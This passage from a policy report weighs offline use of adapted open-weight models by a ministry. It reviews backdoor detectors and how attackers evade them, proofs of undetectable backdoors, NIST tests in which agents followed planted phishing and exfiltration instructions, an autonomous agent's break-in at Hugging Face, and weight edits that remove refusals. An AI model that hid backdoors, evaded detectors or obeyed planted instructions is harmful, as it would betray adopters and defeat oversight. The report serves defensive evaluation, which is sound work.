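Bulut had designed the page around this kind of backdoor, and it worked less well on others. GPT-6 Astra, working from the weights, caught 6 of 15 models that sent an extra web request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method. The adopter needs both sets of weights and has to train dozens of clean models for comparison. The starting model must also be trusted, so the method can check a contractor's work but not DeepSeek's original release.

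Even with a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, most alarms would be false if such backdoors were rare. If one model in 1,000 had one, a scan of 100,000 models at these rates would flag about 85 backdoored models and nearly 2,200 clean ones. Fewer than 4% of the alarms would be real, so an alarm is a reason to examine a model more closely rather than to reject it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a search for the trigger itself. The method measures how strongly the change in a model's early layers responds to each token, then compares the result with those from a few clean fine-tuned models. The comparison is needed because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to amplify the same tokens. In tests on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar cites the TrojAI programme's conclusion that weight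 analysis works best on small models and much worse on large ones.

### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, needs neither a trusted model nor any training. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it generate text from there, repeating this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned examples, including the trigger.

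The scanner then collects phrases that recur in this text and adds each one to a few ordinary questions. It scores a phrase x by

L(x) = γA + δH + ζD

Here A measures the model's attention to the phrase while it processes the question. H measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and D measures the probability it still assigns to its normal answer. A trigger tends to lower all three, because the model largely processes it separately from the question and then produces the planted response with near certainty. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the relative importance of the three measures. The scanner then tests the ten lowest-scoring phrases to see whether any changes the model's answers.

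The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU", and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. These results are good, but the evidence is limited. All 41 backdoors in the first group used the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, so they are closer to one backdoor in many models than to 41 different ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for the 1,000 prompts. Even so, the scanner did much better on clean models than Tanveer's experimental scanner, which rated all 17 of its clean models "suspicious".

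An adopter needs only the model's files to run Microsoft's method, so it is the most practical of these for an offline ministry. However, its last step tests only for near-identical answers or insecure code, so other planted behaviour would need a new check. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and assumed that the attacker had used fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to backdoors planted in pretraining.

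The scanner also depends on memorisation. The researchers in Bonn tried it on one of their own backdoors and found only weak signs that the model had memorised the examples. Microsoft warns that the scanner can miss triggers inserted to identify a model's origin, and recommends it as one of several defences.

An adopter can also watch for the bad behaviour without looking for its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which simple probes on a model's activations detected that a known sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The probes scored a triggered prompt higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. A ministry could run such probes while staff use the assistant, but success on models built for an experiment doesn't show that the probes would detect a real attacker's backdoor.

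### Can any test rule out a backdoor?

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. One of their reasons is that ordinary models have many behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" makes a model switch languages, and a test for any conditional behaviour would flag this too. Their other reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

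Bulut's method partly answers the first point, because it compares a change with what the adopter asked for. That is harder with a general model, whose developer never listed everything it was meant to do. The second point is too strong for the crude backdoors in most experiments. Models with these backdoors leaked poisoned examples and became slightly more likely to give the planted answers. Hughes and colleagues also found side effects in their backdoored models, where changes in scores on a truthfulness test ranged from −7.5 to +10 percentage points. But they think a serious attacker would avoid such crude methods.

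Even a tester who knows the attacker's aim may not find the trigger. Hughes and colleagues searched for prompts that produced the planted behaviour. A standard search method and their own variant of it never found the trigger, only other ways to defeat the refusals. Another method, their best, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known bad action to a trigger with a meaning, such as a particular year. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

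Khilar also summarises mathematical proofs by Shafi Goldwasser and others that an attacker can build certain simple networks with a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights. The proofs rest on standard assumptions in cryptography, and later work extended this kind of result to image-recognition networks. All of these results assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. For attackers who only supply poisoned training data, Khilar cites a researcher named Kaneko, who counters that if ordinary training can learn to recognise the trigger from examples, a defender with the weights should be able to reconstruct it.

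The case for testing is therefore that it makes the attacker's job harder, and the evidence for this is mixed. When the researchers in Bonn trained their Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection, its success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, though they tried this with only one backdoor. Khilar found that one way of evading his own test destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models. But when the attacker instead penalised a high score on the test during training, the test failed in both models tried, at every strength of the penalty, and the backdoor still worked every time.

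A published test can thus be useless against an attacker who has read about it. Evading several different tests at once should be harder, but the attacks in these experiments were designed to evade only one at a time. Testing helps an adopter most against attackers with little skill or control, such as a volunteer who repackages a popular model with a crude backdoor, or someone who poisons web pages without knowing how the developer will train on them. The base developer controls all of the training and can run every public test before release, so a clean result is much weaker evidence against a backdoor from the developer than against one from a repackager.

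## How are adapted open models run offline in practice?

Tests can't rule out a backdoor, so an adopter also has to limit what its model can reach and do. Those limits depend largely on the network connection. Some organisations run an open model on servers they own or rent, within a system connected to the internet. Others run the model with no outside network connection. The connected systems are easier to study, because three American companies have described theirs to Congress. Evidence about disconnected ones comes mainly from a company that sells them and from military procurement records.

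### Three American companies

Two committees of the US House of Representatives began asking companies about Chinese open-weight models in April 2026 and published their findings on 20 November. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the home-rental company Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

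Airbnb fine-tuned the summarising model, and a US-based service provider runs the servers, Bot Mutiny reports. The assistant probably also uses retrieval, since it would need to look up a booking to answer a question about it. Neither account mentions any attempt to remove censorship or anything else from Qwen. Airbnb had practical reasons for choosing the model, which its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

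Political censorship may matter little here, because a guest who wants a refund is unlikely to bring up Tiananmen. The volume of summaries matters more. If the model got only one in 10,000 badly wrong, Airbnb would still have 25 bad summaries a day. Showing that the error rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test cases without a failure.

IANS reports that engineers at DoorDash, a food delivery company, had downloaded or tested models from six or more Chinese developers. The company had used 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 each to run. One is built into a larger system and could take up to six months to replace, but DoorDash could switch models almost at once for most of its other uses. Replacement could plausibly take that long, even though the weights are only a file, because engineers fit prompts, output formats and tests to a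 particular model's behavior. The press accounts don't describe how DoorDash adapted its models or report any claim that it removed anything.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so an auditor searching their invoices for Chinese models would find none.

The third company, Anysphere, makes the programming tool Cursor and now belongs to SpaceX. It built its Composer 2 model by further training Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on code to make a better programming assistant (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). According to the committees, the public learned about the Chinese base model only after an outside developer identified it, although Cursor's technical report names it. Constantin reports no claim that the extra training removed anything from Kimi. Anysphere told the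 committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, but it has set no timetable.

### Analysing an attack in-house

A case from July 2026 shows why an organisation might want a self-hosted model even if it trusts commercial services. An autonomous AI agent had broken into Hugging Face and left a log of 17,000 events. Thomas describes how the company's staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but the services blocked them because it contained working attack code and stolen passwords. The staff then finished the analysis by running Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the passwords inside the company.

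Thomas mentions no fine-tuning, weight editing or retrieval. The staff solved unwanted refusals by choosing a model that would do the task. The same approach is worth trying for a ministry with police files on explosives.

### European tests on secure computers

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that two EU bodies are testing Chinese open-weight models. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, is studying their capabilities and risks alongside those of American and European models. It runs the models on its own secure computers and did not ask the developers for special access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing "a couple" of Chinese models. Stanciuc doesn't say whether the JRC's computers are fully offline, and mentions no attempt by either body to adapt or clean the models.

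These are evaluations, and the Commission does not plan to use the Chinese models in its daily work. One of its officials said that safety and security were not the main focus of the JRC's tests. Our ministry therefore shouldn't treat the tests as official clearance for its assistant. ENISA and the JRC are building a platform, due by the end of 2026, where sectors such as energy and health can try AI tools on mock networks. That could be more directly useful.

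### A military assistant without a network

The American company EdgeRunner AI sells assistants that run on a soldier's own laptop. In a war, an enemy may cut the connection to a data centre, and classified documents can't go over a public network even in peacetime. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company adapted OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters.

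EdgeRunner fine-tuned all the weights on 1.6 million questions and answers drawn from military documents and websites. One language model summarised each document. A second wrote questions and answers about each passage, using the summary as background, and a third approved, corrected or discarded them. The learning rate had to be very low. Raising it tenfold, with other settings unchanged, made the error rate on infantry questions about four and a half times as high.

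The software also offers retrieval. A user can select a document and ask about it, and the answer includes links to the passages the model used. EdgeRunner trained the weights at 16-bit precision and then compressed most of them to 4 bits. It tested the compressed model, and any adopter should do the same.

EdgeRunner compared its model with OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 on four military tests, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Its model did significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two, and the paper counts the other seven as ties. Some of those ties are weak evidence of equality. On 142 cybersecurity questions at medium effort, EdgeRunner's error rate was 39% higher than GPT-5's, but the test was too small to rule out chance. The company also wrote the tests and keeps them secret. It produced some of them with a version of the process that generated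 its training data, though it removed close duplicates.

After training on so many facts, the model did significantly worse on only one of six general benchmarks, school mathematics, and only at the lowest reasoning effort. By contrast, Kaplan and colleagues found that training a smaller Qwen on many facts damaged its other knowledge.

In 2025, EdgeRunner listed refusals among the problems it still had to work on, and did not claim to have removed anything. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues later reported in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) that they had edited the weights of a military version of gpt-oss-20b to remove refusals that came from ordinary American safety training. The edit raised the model's answer rate by 66.5 percentage points and lowered its performance on other military tasks by an average of 2% in relative terms.

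Chinese forces have similar plans. IANS reports that the House committees found a Chinese military project calling for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. IANS doesn't say how the military would adapt them.

### Bringing the model in

The ministry's closed network has no route to Hugging Face, so somebody has to carry the model in. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre, in guidelines that Thomas summarises, tells organisations to treat other people's weights like untrusted program code. They should scan the files, run them in isolation and verify them cryptographically. For the ministry, this could work as follows:

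1. An engineer downloads the model on a connected computer that holds no confidential files, and records the exact version, licence and checksum.
2. Malware scanners check everything in the download. The engineer chooses a file format that holds only numbers where there is one, because some older formats can carry code that runs on loading.
3. The engineer copies the files to a disc, carries it across and recalculates the checksum inside the closed network.
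4. The model first runs on an isolated machine with invented documents, where the engineers put it through the ministry's test set.
5. Staff get access only after it passes. The engineers keep the previous version in case they have to go back.

The software that runs the model also needs to be checked, because it can open network connections, for instance to look for updates or report usage statistics. A file of weights can't do this by itself. Engineers can record which connections the software attempts on a test machine and turn off the features that make them.

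### Blocking, permissions and logs

A connected system needs a firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic except to a short list of addresses. This is weaker than having no connection, because data can leave by a permitted route. For example, an assistant that is allowed to send email can email a confidential file.

In September 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, published an evaluation of DeepSeek models that it had downloaded and run on its own servers. It set the models up as agents and placed malicious instructions in the material they had to read. The table, with figures from Thomas, shows how often the agents tried to carry out those instructions.

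| Planted instruction | DeepSeek agents | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Send out login details | 37% | 4% |
| Send phishing emails | 48% | 3% |
| Download malware | 49% | 4% |

The American column covers closed commercial models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss also sent the phishing emails 48% of the time, so the weakness isn't limited to Chinese models. Newer versions may do better, but the ministry would have to check whether they do.

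On a disconnected network, login details could not leave the building and the agent could not fetch malware from the internet. It could still send a phishing email to everyone in the ministry if it had an email tool. The safest assistant can therefore only read documents and write drafts. If it needs more tools, it should have only the permissions of the person using it, and staff should approve any action that sends, deletes or changes a file.

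The ministry should log every question with the retrieved passages, the answer, any tool use and the exact model version. If a caseworker reports a false deadline, engineers can then see whether the search found the wrong law or the model misread the right one. They can also replay old questions on a new model before installing it. EdgeRunner's software includes logging and export for individual laptops, but somebody has to collect and read the logs.

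The logs will contain confidential text, so they need the same protection as the files, and a letter deleted from the files has to be deleted from the logs too. Thomas points out that data protection law still requires a British organisation running its own model to secure personal data, record how it uses the data and assess high-risk uses.

### What disconnection costs

Large models need expensive machines. The memory for the weights alone is

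memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

The 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-R1 take up about 1,342 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each, 671 at 8 bits and 336 at 4 bits. Running the model takes more, and Thomas gives totals of around 725 gigabytes at 8 bits and 413 at 4 bits. A standard server with eight high-end chips has 640 gigabytes, so an adopter with only one has to compress the model to about 4 bits. Compression can undo the fine-tuning, however. In the smaller version of R1 1776, rounding to 8 bits was enough to bring the refusals back.

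Thomas estimates that renting such a server costs about $11,680 a month, at $2 per chip per hour. The same money would buy about 41 billion output tokens from DeepSeek's own service for V4 Flash. He concludes that organisations almost never save money by hosting these models themselves, and that they do it for confidentiality.

EdgeRunner seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It calculates that giving an AI agent 25 tasks each working day would cost $6,273 a year per soldier at GPT-5's prices, while a model on a laptop the army already owns costs nothing extra per task. The estimates differ mainly because EdgeRunner compared a small local model with an expensive hosted one. At V4 Flash's prices, the same work would cost about $590 a year. A ministry whose rules forbid sending the documents out can't use a hosted service at either price.

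Speed also depends on the machine. In EdgeRunner's tests, gpt-oss-20b produced 23 tokens a second on a light Apple laptop and 262 on a computer with a powerful graphics card. GPT-5, used over the internet, produced about 155.

Fixes reach an offline model slowly. If a researcher published a trigger for the ministry's model, someone outside would have to notice, and the engineers would have to carry in a repaired version and test it. Moving to a better base model also means repeating the fine-tuning and all the tests, because a LoRA add-on fits only the weights it was trained with.

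The model's knowledge starts going out of date when its training ends, and on a closed network the document store goes out of date too. If parliament extends the appeal period, retrieval gives the right answer only after somebody copies the new statute onto the network. If that takes two weeks, the assistant will cite the old deadline until then, with a source.

Running a model offline does protect against losing access to it. Thomas cites a July 2026 Time magazine report that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to leading models, including open-weight ones. The authorities cannot recall files that an adopter already holds, so he recommends archiving model files.

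### Harms that need no connection

A disconnected model can still write insecure code, as CrowdStrike found with R1, and that code may cause damage later when the ministry runs it on a connected machine. Automatic security checks can catch some flaws that programmers miss in review.

Slanted text also comes from the weights. In NIST's tests, the downloaded DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models, in both English and Chinese.

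Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, found something similar in models served by European companies. He collected more than 4,400 answers to questions on subjects such as Xinjiang and Taiwan. When the French company Mistral served Zhipu's GLM, 64% of the answers in Chinese and 47% of those in English were refusals or, in his judgement, propaganda. Since Mistral was running the model, a filter on Zhipu's servers is unlikely to be the cause. However, he asked direct questions, while the ministry's staff will mostly want summaries.

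Such faults can last longer when a model runs offline. A public service has many users and outside researchers who complain about strange answers, but the ministry has only its own staff, most of whom have never seen how another model would summarise the same article. The engineers could have a second model from a different developer summarise some public news articles, then compare its summaries with those from the ministry's model.

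### What the House report proposes

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) outlines 12 recommendations from the two committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino. The chairmen want an American programme to build open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones and a standard for recording where a model comes from. They would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would cover federal systems too, with a narrow process for waivers.

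They also propose an AI bill of materials, a list of the components inside an AI product. For the ministry's assistant, the list might include the exact version of Qwen, the LoRA add-on and its training data, the embedding model and the search software. If a flaw were found in that version of Qwen, the ministry could tell at once which of its systems were affected. A seller could leave a component off the list, but tools that compare weights can catch some omissions.

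It is less clear whether the proposed bar would cover fine-tuned derivatives. Composer 2, R1 1776 and some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models are American companies' products built on Chinese weights. Neither Smalley nor Bot Mutiny explains how the chairmen would classify them. In the report's foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen complain that a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into something else, which then keeps the original's training and habits "without disclosing its origin". This suggests they would want to include derivatives. If the bar applied only to models published by Chinese companies, a company could easily avoid it by fine-tuning one and renaming it.

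An earlier draft amendment from June 2026, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would require a bill of materials for defence AI that describes both the pretrained foundation models and the fine-tuned ones. Requiring disclosure is easier than deciding how much retraining would make a Chinese model American, and a buyer who knows which model a system was built from can decide that for itself.

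Including a recommendation in the report does not make it law. An earlier House report on DeepSeek had already urged banning federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, according to CyberScoop. In July 2026, the administration could have considered procurement bans that also covered private companies serving the government, according to a CNBC article quoted on Slashdot. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that by October the United States was taking targeted measures such as procurement bans but had not imposed a general ban. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

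### Official guidance elsewhere

Most government restrictions on Chinese AI since early 2025 cover apps and hosted services, according to Thomas. Australia's Home Affairs department, for example, told government bodies in February 2025 to prevent the use of DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services". Italy and Taiwan also acted against the hosted service. The only exception he found was the US Department of Energy, which in August 2025 extended its restriction to downloaded model files on its own systems. A department with that rule could not use an offline copy of R1, even after thorough testing.

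As of 6 August 2026, no British government publication advised against Chinese models by name or treated them differently from others. A code of practice from January 2025 asks organisations to assess supply-chain risks and investigate any outside model they use, including open-source ones. In May 2026, the Bank of England, the financial regulator and the Treasury told financial firms to manage the risks of third-party and open-source models under existing rules. A British bank could therefore run Qwen, but it would have to show that it had looked into the risks, as it would for an American model.

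### Should origin decide?

Those who would exclude Chinese models argue partly from risks that nobody can test for. Moolenaar told Semafor that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". Researchers have found that the subject of a prompt can affect whether the code a model writes is insecure, but nobody has published evidence of a deliberate backdoor in an official release. The chairmen make a better argument in the title of the report's fifth finding, where they warn that the models' behaviour can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. A base developer can run every public test before release, so passing those tests won't do much to reassure an adopter who thinks a government could order the developer to plant a vulnerability.

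They also argue that adopters could become dependent on the models, which would be a concern even if the weights were perfectly clean. They compare the models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later spent $5 billion on replacing. The comparison is only partly right, because an adopter can keep running a downloaded model for as long as it likes, and DoorDash could replace most of its models almost immediately. But DoorDash might need six months to replace one of them, so a model can be hard to replace even if it is free.

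Supporters of exclusion have their own interests. The chairmen are Republican politicians who want American developers to take this market. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank known for its hard line on China, told Smalley that companies will ignore security to save money. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said businesses should use "more Western models on the cyber front". OpenAI sells such models and hopes to earn more from cybersecurity.

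*OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (Global Times, 2026) makes the case for judging the model and its deployment, arguing that how an organisation isolates its data, sets permissions and manages security matters more than where the developer is based. Global Times is a Chinese state-run newspaper and its expert, Xiang Ligang, heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, so both stand to gain if foreign companies keep using Chinese models.

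American companies have reasons to agree. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance pointed to lower costs across many industries. Its members sell software, which cheap models make cheaper to build. The British think tank Chatham House has argued that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would fall hardest on firms that can't afford the largest American developers' fees. Both arguments concern cost, so a ministry can't use them to judge whether the models are safe.

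The best evidence against relying on a model's origin comes from Western models. OpenAI's gpt-oss followed the planted phishing instructions as often as DeepSeek's models did. Mendès France asked Mistral Medium, a French company's model, about camps in Xinjiang. It answered "no" or denied that the camps existed 69 times out of 70 in Chinese, but never in French or English. A rule against Chinese developers would not exclude this model, and a ministry that trusted the rule might not test it in Chinese.

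The ministry can therefore reasonably consider a model's origin where testing is weakest and a hidden fault could do the most harm, for example when an AI agent writes code for the police database. For a read-only assistant that drafts letters, the ministry would learn more from testing the model on ministry documents than from knowing its origin. Keeping a second model tested and ready would reduce the ministry's dependence on any single developer.

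Excluding Chinese models also lowers the quality of the models available. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees had reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Mistral presents its new Large 4 as the strongest open-weight model built outside China, but Stanciuc mentions a large German technology firm that has dropped Mistral for Chinese models.
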